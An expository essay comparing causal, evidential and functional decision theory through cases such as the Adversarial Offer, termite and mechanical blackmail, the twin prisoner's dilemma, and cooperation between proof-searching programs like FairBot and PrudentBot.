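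In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz uses a similar idea to answer the opt-out case. On the version of CDT he prefers, an option must maximise expected utility at the moment of choice, after the agent has taken account of her inclination to choose it. Buying a box fails, because an agent who is about to buy box 1 should think that box 2 is better. Buying nothing fails too, so she should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how her indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. Schwarz points out that she will do better than an EDT agent, who buys nothing.

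That advantage exists only if the EDT agent cannot do the same. Given an unpredictable coin, EDT and FDT agents would also toss it, because whichever box it chose would be full half the time.

Tossing a coin does not reliably protect followers of ordinary CDT, either. Its value is an average of the values of the two boxes, which is never higher than the value of the better box, so a CDT agent never strictly prefers to toss. If the boxes seem equally good, she may break the tie alphabetically instead, and the seller can predict that. He can also watch whether she tosses a coin and empty both boxes if she does. Tossing would then lose her about $1, so she chooses a box without it, and the original argument applies again.

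Schwarz accepts that there is no stable choice if the seller can foresee how indecision ends. He thinks that buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, in which case the agent need not pay the $0.20 on Monday. But he offers no rule that would lead a CDT agent to buy nothing. He also considers that no choice may be rationally required or forbidden in such a situation. On that view, someone who expects to "stupidly" buy a box on Tuesday is right to pay the $0.20.

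### Choosing only ratifiable options

Schwarz's requirement resembles an older proposal that a CDT agent should choose only ratifiable options, meaning those that still look best once she is sure she will take them. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable option in Newcomb's problem, but the Adversarial Offer has no ratifiable options. If she is sure she will buy box 1, she would rather buy box 2, and vice versa. If she is sure she will buy nothing, she thinks both boxes are probably full and would rather buy one.

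Giving her a coin makes one option ratifiable, which is to take each box with probability ½. The seller can prevent this by leaving both boxes empty whenever he predicts that she will randomise. If she is sure she will toss the coin, she then expects both boxes to be empty and would rather buy nothing.

Schwarz discusses another case from Gallow, which causes trouble even though a ratifiable option exists. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she is predicted to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and −$100 in the one before it, meaning its holder must pay $100.

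Suppose she has taken A. If she is about to keep it, A probably holds $0 and B holds $100, so swapping would gain her $40. If she is about to swap, A probably holds −$100 and B holds $0, so swapping still gains her $40. Swapping is therefore ratifiable, so she swaps. If the predictor is perfect, she pays $60 for a box worth nothing. An EDT agent keeps her first box and breaks even.

Schwarz compares this case to Newcomb's problem. The predictor puts $0 in the box an EDT agent first takes and −$100 in the box a CDT agent first takes, so Schwarz thinks the set-up is biased against CDT agents. Even so, he says it "really seems odd" to pay $60 to swap one box for another when all three were equally attractive at the start.

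### Policies and cautious probabilities

A CDT agent who chose a policy on Monday and kept to it on Tuesday would not pay to cancel the sale, because refusing both offers leaves her $0.20 better off than paying, whatever is in the boxes. Committing to a policy prevents the guaranteed loss but not the expected one. The prediction was made on Sunday, so on Monday her best policy still seems to be to buy a box. To refuse both offers, she would have to judge her policies from her standpoint before the prediction.

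As in other problems, the result depends on which starting point the agent uses. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a predictor who scans an agent on Friday for a Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent judges policies from just before her first decision, she takes both boxes. But if she also had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, her starting point comes before the scan, so she takes one box, although the peppermint has nothing to do with Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision, using the couple's joint account. If both spouses follow CDT, the wife pays, and it is unclear how a rule for one person's policies would stop her.

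Their most promising repair keeps CDT's view of causation but changes how the buyer handles her ignorance. She might consider several probability assignments for the seller's prediction instead of settling on one. On one assignment, box 1 is 75 per cent likely to be empty, and on another, box 2 is. If she judges each option by the assignment that is worst for it, buying either box is worth −$0.25 and buying nothing is worth $0, so she refuses the offer. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because one-boxing is causally dominated.

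The same rule would lead her to buy the random coin. Each city is worth about $0 if she assumes that Death is probably there, while the coin is worth $499 wherever he is. So someone can avoid the most embarrassing results for CDT without one-boxing or believing that her choice settles a prediction. (She still won't climb Olympus, because that is dominated.)

But she will sometimes be too cautious. Suppose nobody is predicting her, and a stranger offers her a $1 ticket on either heads or tails that pays $3 if it wins. She knows nothing about the coin's bias. An agent who assumes the worst about each ticket may refuse both, even though someone with a single probability for heads would find at least one worth buying.

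### Accepting the loss

Lu's last defence is that Death has put the CDT agent in a bad situation, and that rationality only requires her to make the best of it. Causalists say the same about the two-boxer who leaves with $1,000. This defence is harder to make for someone who buys an empty box. At least one of the two boxes always holds $3. When hers is empty, as it usually is, she has chosen the worst of her options, since buying the other box would have gained her $2 and buying nothing would have saved her $1. Although she didn't know which box was full, she knew that whichever one she chose would probably be empty.

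According to Schwarz, Gallow has a different defense of agents who lose money over a series of choices. Gallow compares a person's earlier and later selves to herders who ruin a shared pasture even though each of them acts rationally. Schwarz, who is a causal decision theorist himself, does not think the comparison works, because each herder cares about his own cattle, while the earlier and later selves in these puzzles both want the largest total payoff.

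A causalist who denies that Dutch books show anything about rationality would also have to reject some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept those arguments but dismiss Dutch books against causal decision theory. They are more cautious about cases that involve a sequence of choices, and want more research on what such cases can prove. Someone who disregarded those cases would still have to deal with the original sale, which involves only one decision.

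A causal decision theorist could also reply that followers of other theories waste money too. In one of Gallow's examples, a perfect predictor puts $100 in each of two boxes if he predicts that the agent will take the left one, and $10 in each if he predicts that she will take the right one. The right box is free, but an EDT agent would pay up to $90 for the left one. An observer who can see $100 in both boxes would think she is wasting money. An FDT agent would also pay if the prediction depended on her decision function. But both agents end up with at least $10, which is all they would have got by taking the right box. The example can therefore persuade only someone who already evaluates acts as CDT does, whereas a CDT agent who buys an empty box ends up with less money than she started with.

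### Which theories refuse

The losses don't extend to every problem where CDT and EDT disagree. Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* tries to show that they do, by attaching side bets to the agent's options. A commenter objects that the bets change which option is best, which changes the beliefs the argument relies on, and concludes that Demski's method exploits agents in cases like Death in Damascus but not in all such disagreements. Someone could therefore think that CDT is wrong when its advice is unstable but right about Newcomb's problem, where its advice is stable. Gallow's three-box case is evidence against that compromise, but it isn't conclusive because the first choice in it is unstable.

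Even if the argument succeeds against CDT, it does little for FDT in particular. With perfect predictors in every case except the sale, the results are:

| Problem | CDT agent | EDT and FDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer | buys a box: −$0.25 on average | buy nothing: $0 |
| Adversarial Offer with opt-out | pays to cancel: −$0.20 | refuse both offers: $0 |
| Death in Damascus | may stay or flee: $0 or −$1 | stay: $0 |
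| Random Coin | refuses the coin: $0 | buy it: $499 on average |
| Death on Olympus | goes to a city: $0 | climb: $500 |
| Gallow's three boxes | swaps: −$60 | keep the first box: $0 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer list several other theories that recommend one-boxing and would also refuse the sale, including Gauthier's and Spohn's. Levinstein and Soares say that EDT reaches the right answer about Olympus for the wrong reason, because it treats the link with Death's prediction as just another correlation. To show that the reason is wrong, they need a case where an EDT agent does worse by following it, and none of these cases shows that.

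EDT also recommends refusing under weaker conditions. It requires only that the buyer's choice be good evidence of what the seller predicted, whereas an FDT agent refuses only if the prediction depends on her decision function. Suppose the seller notices that people tend to pick the box nearer their writing hand, and fills the boxes according to which hand each buyer writes with. If an FDT agent knew his method, she could buy the box farther from her writing hand and make $2. If she knew only that he used some physical trait, she would hold the contents fixed, as a CDT agent does, and expect to gain $0.50 or more from at least one box. She would then buy a box, and if she broke ties the way most people do, she would usually find it empty.

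## Resisting blackmail, and predictors who take money from evidential decision theorists

An EDT agent refuses the seller's boxes and buys the random coin, so the cases that count against CDT give her no reason to switch to FDT. To persuade her, FDT's supporters need a predictor who profits from EDT agents in particular. Soares and Fallenstein devised one, and Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with termites and call it "XOR blackmail", where XOR means "exactly one of the two". They also describe a blackmailer who takes money from both CDT and EDT agents but usually leaves FDT agents alone.

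### The termite letter

An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but scrupulously honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts, always correctly, whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to ask for it. He writes only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. In the letter he explains this rule, without revealing which case is true, and asks for the money.

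An EDT agent reads the letter and reasons that if she pays, her house must be free of termites and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she must have termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays.

| | She has termites | She has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | no letter; loses $1,000,000 | letter; loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | letter; loses $1,000,000 | no letter; loses nothing |

Her willingness to pay affects whether the letter comes, but not whether there are termites. If the probability of termites is *t*, someone who would pay expects to lose $1,000,000 × *t* + $1,000 × (1 − *t*), and someone who would refuse expects to lose $1,000,000 × *t*. The policy of paying therefore costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − *t*) on average, or $900 if the chance of termites is 10 per cent.

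In the preprint of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares charge the payer $1,000 in every state, including those where no letter comes and she has nothing to pay. Their calculation therefore makes the policy of paying cost $1,000 more than refusing, whatever the probability *t* of termites. This overstates the difference by $1,000 × *t*, but refusing is still better.

Soares and Fallenstein's original story has larger sums. A program that trades shares assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million under the same kind of rule. If the program follows EDT, it pays whenever there is no scandal, at an average cost of $99.6 million. The scandal costs it only $600,000 on average.

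In *termite dilemma*, a LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail, because the predictor did not put the termites there. He points out that a refuser who receives the letter gets a valuable warning for free. The predictor gains nothing directly by writing to her, though he might do it to keep his credibility with EDT agents.

### Why CDT and FDT agents refuse

CDT and FDT agents both hold the infestation fixed when they compare paying with refusing, so both see that paying only loses them money. But they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each of them has termites and has received the letter. The CDT agent says that if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would be $1,000 poorer, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent says that if her decision function had returned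 "pay", the predictor would not have written to her, and she would still have had termites but no warning. Both agents refuse to pay here, but the difference does affect what they do when a blackmailer makes a real threat.

The cosmic ray case showed that a correlation with her own act can trap an EDT agent, but there she escapes if she starts out expecting to take the $100. Changing her expectations does not help her with the letter. Even if she is 99.9 per cent sure that she will pay, and therefore nearly sure that her house is sound, when she considers refusing she must still suppose that the predictor followed his rule, and therefore that she has termites.

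Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that self-knowledge doesn't help EDT here, although the tickle defence does help it in the smoking lesion. When the predictor is infallible, the agent's act is still informative even if she knows her own cravings and inclinations. Requiring her choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either, because paying still looks best to her once she is sure she will pay.

They make one exception, for an agent who assigns zero probability to paying. They say she refuses because she cannot suppose that she pays. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts this account of EDT. Many philosophers allow an agent to condition on events of zero probability, and he sees no reason to rank an undefined value below every defined one. Even if the exception holds, it is a weak defence of EDT, because someone would first have to convince the agent that she will choose correctly.

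The argument about self-knowledge depends on the predictor being infallible. Suppose he relies on an imperfect scan of her inclinations, and she knows exactly what the scan showed. Then she knows what he predicted and can work out from the letter whether she has termites. Paying would give her no further evidence about the termites, so she would refuse. He can exploit her only if he can predict her choice better than she can by introspection.

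### What an evidentialist can say

Suppose there are 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, and one house in ten in each group has termites. The predictor sends letters to 900 payers, who lose $1,000 each, and to 100 refusers, who lose $1,000,000 each. Among people who get a letter, the payers are much better off, and an evidentialist can say that this comparison is the one that matters to someone holding a letter.

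But that comparison leaves out the 100 payers who have termites and never hear from the predictor. When everyone is counted, payers lose $100,900 on average and refusers lose $100,000. Evidentialists who point to the wealth of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem compare everyone who plays, whatever was in the box, so they would need a reason not to count everyone here.

A better reply is to have the EDT agent settle her policy before any letter comes. She would then compare the two overall averages and refuse. Even an ordinary EDT agent who foresaw the letter would pay up to $900 for a filter that sent it to her spam folder. So the termite letter is evidence against updating before choosing, but it doesn't show that an agent needs FDT's notion of logical dependence.

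In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) try to isolate what is wrong with EDT. They defend David Lewis's charge that EDT's followers manage the news, but they think Newcomb's problem illustrates it poorly, because FDT agents also take one box and do not manage the news. They think XOR blackmail supports the charge, and they offer a case without a predictor that they consider stronger.

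A gang abducts a man named John and tosses a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he goes through two rounds in a cell, and in each a light flashes green or red. After heads it is green 90 per cent of the time, and after tails it is red 90 per cent of the time. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is red regardless of how the coin landed. The gang then erases his memory. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is.

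If John doesn't pay, the red light makes torture 90 per cent likely. If he does, the two flashes must be either red and red, or green and red. In the first case torture is 90 per cent likely, because he rigged the second flash and it carries no information. In the second case the green and the red cancel out, so torture is 50 per cent likely. John can't rule out either case, so his estimate falls between 50 and 90 per cent. Paying is therefore good news, and EDT tells him to pay. CDT and FDT agents keep the dollar, because nothing they do affects the coin.

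Some philosophers hold that when John sees red "now", he learns only that he sees red at least once. On that view, paying would not be good news. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the problem by making one flash bright and the other dim, in a random order, so that no two flashes look alike. On all the main theories of such evidence, torture is then about 86.7 per cent likely if he pays and 90 per cent likely if he doesn't.

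An EDT agent who pays for a blindfold in Newcomb's problem at least prevents a later choice that she expects to dislike, but John's payment only buys extra red lights, which make each one a weaker sign of torture. People who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and they are a dollar or two poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein use this to turn the "why aren't you rich?" argument against EDT.

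They grant that requiring a ratifiable choice would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they distrust such requirements because these sometimes rule out every option. Before the coin toss, an evidentialist could also adopt a policy of never paying, since torture is then 50 per cent likely whatever she plans. The case is a serious objection to ordinary EDT, but it gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT.

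### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares use a case with a real threat to argue that functional decision theory does better than both of its rivals. A blackmailer has information that incriminates him and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He cannot stop the program once it is running. He does not want to ruin himself, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. She receives notice that it is running.

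These details rule out the ordinary reasons for refusing. In real life a victim might hope that the blackmailer will lose his nerve, but here a program carries out the threat without anyone having to decide. CDT and EDT agents pay because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. This time the EDT agent's payment actually stops the program, rather than just giving her good news. The blackmailer can foresee that these agents will pay, so he targets them.

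An FDT agent facing blackmail compares two outputs of her decision function. If it returns "pay", the blackmailer threatens her and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", he foresees that and leaves her alone. She refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never threatens her. The same reasoning leads her to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the driver would leave her to die if her decision function returned "refuse".

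If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, refusing has a cost. Let *ε* be the chance that he wrongly threatens someone who would refuse, and suppose he always threatens people who would pay. Refusing then costs $1,000,000 × *ε* on average, and paying costs $1,000. Refusing is better as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the FDT agent refuses at an error rate of 0.09 per cent, where refusing costs $900. They then say she would pay if the rate were "0.011%". That must be a misprint for 0.11 per cent, since refusing would cost only $110 at the printed rate but $1,100 at the corrected one.

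### Threats from people who predict badly, or not at all

The calculation changes if the blackmailer also misses some of the people who would pay. If he threatens payers with probability *q*, demands *d* and can do damage *D*, refusing is better when *εD* is less than *qd*, or

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{q} < \frac{d}{D}$$

The left side measures how well he can tell refusers from payers, and the right side measures how large his demand is compared with the harm he threatens. For a demand of $1,000 and a threatened loss of $1,000,000, the results are:

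| Blackmailer | Payers he threatens | Refusers he threatens | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent predictor | 100% | 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | refuses |
| Slightly worse predictor | 100% | 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | pays |
| Poor predictor | 60% | 40% | $600 | $400,000 | pays |
| Makes no predictions | 100% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | pays |

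An FDT agent gives in to some threats. If a mugger threatens everyone he meets, refusing to pay does not make him less likely to threaten her, so she hands over her purse.

The size of the demand matters as much as the quality of the prediction. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the blackmailer demands $100 million and threatens a loss of $150 million. An FDT agent refuses if he threatens refusers less than two-thirds as often as payers, so she would refuse a predictor just slightly better than the poor one in the table. But a blackmailer who wrongly threatens 1 per cent of refusers can still get almost $10,000 from her by threatening a loss of $1,000,000. Being an FDT agent therefore limits how much he can demand from her, but protects her fully only if he never makes a mistake.

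Choosing a policy is enough to explain refusal in ordinary blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein say that an updateless version of CDT would refuse too. They think it would still pay in retro blackmail, where the prediction comes from the system's original code, so retro blackmail is the better argument for logical dependence.

### Refusing once the threat has arrived

Schwarz asks the reader to imagine having committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He predicts people's reactions extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He responds to the argument that people who refuse rarely face blackmail with "How is that even relevant? You are being blackmailed."

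A commenter on Schwarz's post replied in 2022 that FDT agents pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz granted that the answer depends on how fallible the blackmailer is. But his objection requires only that FDT recommend ruin over losing a dollar for some possible blackmailer, and it does so if the blackmailer is reliable enough.

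The 0.09 per cent case shows what each side cares about. Of 10,000 people who would refuse, the blackmailer wrongly threatens nine, who lose $9 million between them. The same number of people who would pay would lose $10 million, so the refusers do better as a group. Yet each of the nine knows she could save $999,000 by paying. An FDT agent among them still refuses, even though she can see that the blackmailer predicted wrongly.

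A causal decision theorist can say that the refusers have a useful trait that leads nine of them to a terrible act. FDT's supporters answer that nobody can have the trait and also plan to pay if she turns out to be one of the nine. One LessWrong commenter, quoted by a reader of Schwarz's blog, goes further and argues that a person receiving a threat can't assume she is real rather than a hypothetical version of herself that the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement about blackmail from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares call it an odd conclusion that someone in real life should refuse after receiving the letter.

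Schwarz also thinks that people can deter blackmailers without FDT. A CDT agent with a strong sense of pride might prefer ruin to giving in. In mechanical blackmail, she would refuse if her pride were worth more than $999,000 to her, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave her alone. Unlike an FDT agent, she would also refuse a blackmailer who threatens everybody, and would lose the full $1,000,000 without deterring anyone. The 2022 commenter objects that building refusal into an agent's desires confuses her goals with her strategy for reaching them. This objection matters more to someone designing a machine to pursue a given goal than to Schwarz, who is asking what sort of agent would succeed in a world like ours.

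### When the blackmailer commits too

A blackmailer who knows that FDT agents refuse to pay blackmailers who can predict their response might try to gain by ignoring his predictions, for example by setting up a program that threatens everyone and that he can't switch off. If he would have done this whatever FDT agents were disposed to do, an FDT agent pays, because refusing can't prevent the threat.

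The blackmailer gains $1,000 from each person who pays and loses $1,000,000 whenever someone refuses, so he profits only if more than 99.9 per cent of his targets pay. If he set up the program because he had worked out that agents like his target would give in, his decision depended on her decision function, and she should refuse. If he acted out of spite or miscalculated, his decision did not depend on it, and she should pay. She may receive the same letter in both cases, so she has to estimate which kind of blackmailer she is facing.

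The problem is harder if each of them can foresee the other's policy. Their payoffs are:

| | She pays if threatened | She refuses if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens everyone | he gains $1,000; she loses $1,000 | each loses $1,000,000 |
| He threatens only people who would pay | he gains $1,000; she loses $1,000 | nobody gains or loses |

Two combinations of policies are stable, meaning neither person would gain by changing policy alone. In one, he threatens everyone and she pays. In the other, he threatens only people who would pay, and she refuses. He prefers the first and she prefers the second, so each would like to commit first. If he commits to threatening everyone while she commits to refusing every threat, both lose $1,000,000.

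Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this conflict by having the blackmailer only react to his prediction of what the victim will do. If he also chooses a policy, FDT's formula requires her to know whether his policy would change if hers did. He needs to know the same about her, but FDT has no settled account of logical dependence that either could use to work this out. The lack of such an account also benefits the player who demands $9 of the $10 in the bargaining game.

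## Cooperation with copies and with similar reasoners

A blackmailer and his victim want opposite things, so each gains by committing first. Two players who reason in exactly the same way can't gain this advantage over each other, but supporters of FDT think they can cooperate without any commitment.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case for FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two choose in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Their payoffs are:

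| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | agent gets nothing; twin gets $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | agent gets $1,001,000; twin gets nothing | $1,000 each |

A CDT agent reasons that she cannot affect her twin's choice and that defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they both defect and get $1,000 each. An EDT agent cooperates because her own cooperation would be almost conclusive evidence that her twin cooperated too. An FDT agent also cooperates. She treats her reasoning as a process her twin is going through too, and asks what it should conclude. She gets $1,000,000 if it concludes in favor of cooperating and $1,000 if it concludes in favor of defecting.

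David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma is Newcomb's problem in another form. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the million dollars in the opaque box, and defecting corresponds to taking the extra $1,000. Yet many people find defection harder to defend than two-boxing. A two-boxer can complain that the predictor rewards irrational people, but a defector can't make that complaint because the twin isn't rewarding anyone.

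Defection looks even worse if the players are computer programs. Suppose a program always gives the same output for the same input and is designed to maximize only its own money. Someone copies it, moves the copy far away and gives both programs the same inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, so the payoffs are the same as before. Unless a machine malfunctions, both programs will make the same choice, and neither could choose differently from the other even if someone offered it a prize for doing so. Two of the four outcomes in the table therefore cannot happen, and in each column the argument for defecting compares a possible outcome with an impossible one.

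A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still recommend defecting, because the program's choice does not cause the copy's choice. If the copy has sent the million, the program gains nothing by sending one back, and anyone who could see what the copy had done would advise taking the $1,000. She can add that in a deterministic world only one outcome of any choice is possible, yet people still sensibly ask what would happen if they chose otherwise, as when deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

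Her position is consistent, but she can't blame the result on a predictor, because there isn't one in this case. The program does not get the million only because its copy followed the same advice.

A causal decision theorist also can't easily justify cooperating by being unsure which copy she is, as some do with similar uncertainty in Newcomb's problem. A program that doesn't know which copy it is still knows that any money it sends will go to the other one, so it will keep the $1,000 unless it cares how much the other copy gets.

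A CDT agent who judges policies from a time before the copying does cooperate, because the copy will inherit her policy. But suppose the twins don't come from copying. Two civilisations in distant galaxies independently build machines that compute the same decision function, and the machines face this dilemma. One machine's policy could never have affected the other's, so this kind of CDT agent defects. FDT agents cooperate, which gives supporters of FDT a reason to prefer it to policy-choosing CDT. An EDT agent would also cooperate if she knew that both machines computed the same function.

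### Where EDT and FDT agents part

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that EDT agents already cooperate with a twin. To distinguish FDT from EDT, we need a case in which two players' choices are correlated even though they don't reason alike.

We can model such a case on the smoking lesion. Two sisters who grew up apart face the same payoffs as the twins. They either both have or both lack a gene that makes people more likely to cooperate, in a way they cannot notice. In past games, pairs of sisters made the same choice 90 per cent of the time. The agent is one of the sisters and doesn't know whether she has the gene.

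If she follows EDT, she values cooperating at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and defecting at 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so she cooperates. If she follows FDT and knows that only the gene links their choices, she holds her sister's choice fixed and defects. She ends up $1,000 richer than if she had followed EDT with the same sister.

The case has the same weaknesses as the smoking lesion. A supporter of EDT can reasonably doubt that her choice would still be evidence of the gene if she made it by calculating expected utilities.

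FDT also differs from EDT and CDT when the twins move in turn and the second sees the first's move. This amounts to the transparent Newcomb problem with the first twin as the predictor. If an EDT or CDT agent sees that her twin has cooperated, she defects for the extra $1,000. Her twin foresees this and defects first, so they get $1,000 each.

If both twins follow FDT, they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. EDT agents who chose a policy before the game would cooperate too, so cooperation in this case does not require FDT's account of dependence.

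### How similar two reasoners must be

Few real reasoners are exact twins. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability *p*, whichever choice she makes. Cooperating is then better for an EDT agent if

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p \;>\; 1{,}000\,p + 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which is true when *p* is above 50.05 per cent, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the gain from defecting. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 otherwise), *p* has to be above 75 per cent.

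Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the other player is sufficiently more likely to cooperate when the agent cooperates than when she defects. The difference has to exceed 0.1 percentage points in the twins' game and 50 percentage points in Soares and Fallenstein's. How often the players make the same choice doesn't measure this difference. Two strangers who each cooperate 90 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, will match in 82 per cent of games, but neither one's choice is evidence about the other's.

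An FDT agent counts only the part of this difference that comes from a shared decision function. Let *r* be the probability that the other player computes the same function as she does, and suppose that his choice otherwise doesn't depend on hers. Cooperating gains her *r* × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she cooperates if *r* is above 0.1 per cent. In the twins' game, she should therefore cooperate even with a stranger who has a 0.2 per cent chance of computing her function.

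*r* is much harder to determine. Giving the twins different-colored hats would probably not affect their choices, but a signal light showing one twin that the other had already chosen might affect them a lot, because some people lose interest in cooperating once the other person has chosen. Two people can also share most of their habits and still think differently about this dilemma. FDT gives no general rule for deciding when two such people are computing the same function.

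### Voters and gym visits

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to groups. In their example, ten agents each decide whether to spend $1,000 to get to a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. They say that if everyone knows that all ten follow CDT, nobody will vote unless they are already convinced that the others will. FDT agents see that their decisions depend on the same function, so they all vote out of self-interest rather than altruism, and each ends up $999,000 richer.

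With these numbers, this is a poor case against CDT. Unlike cooperating with a twin, voting isn't causally dominated, because a vote brings in $1 million if the other nine also vote. A CDT agent will vote if she thinks there is more than a 0.1 per cent chance of that. If she gives each of them an independent 50 per cent chance of voting, the chance that all nine do is 1 in 512, and her vote is worth about $1,953 in expectation. Even 47 per cent each would be enough. CDT agents who started out undecided would therefore vote too.

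A different prize would make the case stronger. Suppose each of the ten receives $500 for every vote cast. Voting still costs $1,000 but brings the voter only $500, so CDT agents don't vote, whatever they expect the others to do, and they get nothing. If ten FDT agents vote, each receives $5,000, or $4,000 after the cost of voting. An FDT agent in a mixed group would vote if she thought that at least two of the others were deciding the same way she was.

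The other example is about one person at different times. An agent values getting fit, which takes a few dozen gym visits, at $1,000,000, and she values skipping a visit at $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say a CDT agent will always skip, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to make her go later. An FDT agent goes, because she sees that her later decisions will be like today's and expects to keep going if she goes today and to keep skipping if she skips.

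Whether CDT fails here depends on the deadline. If the agent needs 36 visits in 36 weeks, a CDT agent who has made 35 will make the last one, since it brings her $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000. A week earlier she can foresee this, so she goes then too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first week.

Without a deadline, a CDT agent skips whether or not she thinks her later selves will go. If she thinks they will, she loses nothing by starting later, and if she thinks they won't, she sees today's visit as wasted. The FDT agent avoids this only if she treats her decisions in different weeks as the same, but they differ slightly because each week she knows how many visits she has already made.

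### Programs that read each other's code

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face dilemmas like these often, because programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. Game theorists had already studied programs that can read each other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a "program equilibrium" for games in which each player submits a program and each program receives the other's source code before choosing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes this equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing which program to submit, meaning neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

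The simplest cooperative program checks whether its opponent's code is identical to its own, cooperates if it is, and defects otherwise. Two players who submit this program both cooperate, and neither could gain by switching to another program. But if one player adds a comment to her code, the two programs will defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what her program does.

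A more flexible program might simulate its opponent and copy its move. Two such programs would never finish, because each would be simulating the other simulating it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using programs that search for proofs. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

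It might seem that two FairBots would wait for each other forever, or that they could just as well both defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved. Let *S* be a statement. Löb's theorem says that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can prove *S* itself. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Let *S* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
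2. If *S* is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes *S* true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code, so arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove *S*.
5. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, in an unpublished draft. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and can even use somewhat different systems of logic.

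FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, and if the axioms of arithmetic are true, anything it proves from them is true. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would earn more by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues see this as a mistake. They jokingly compare such a program to a cold virus, which could mutate to make its host sicker but doesn't, and to which nobody feels they owe anything in return. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof assumes that arithmetic is consistent, because otherwise PrudentBot could not prove that a copy of itself would defect against that program.

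With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each program earns:

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten version of itself | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checker | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot behaves much as an FDT agent would, cooperating where the other player's choice depends on its own and defecting where it doesn't. But a programmer doesn't have to accept FDT to submit it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the FairBot proof to show that two FairBots are in Nash equilibrium. If a programmer who follows CDT faces an opponent who has submitted FairBot, she gets 2 by submitting FairBot too and 1 by submitting a program that defects. Submitting FairBot causes the other program to cooperate, so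 CDT already recommends this kind of conditional commitment.

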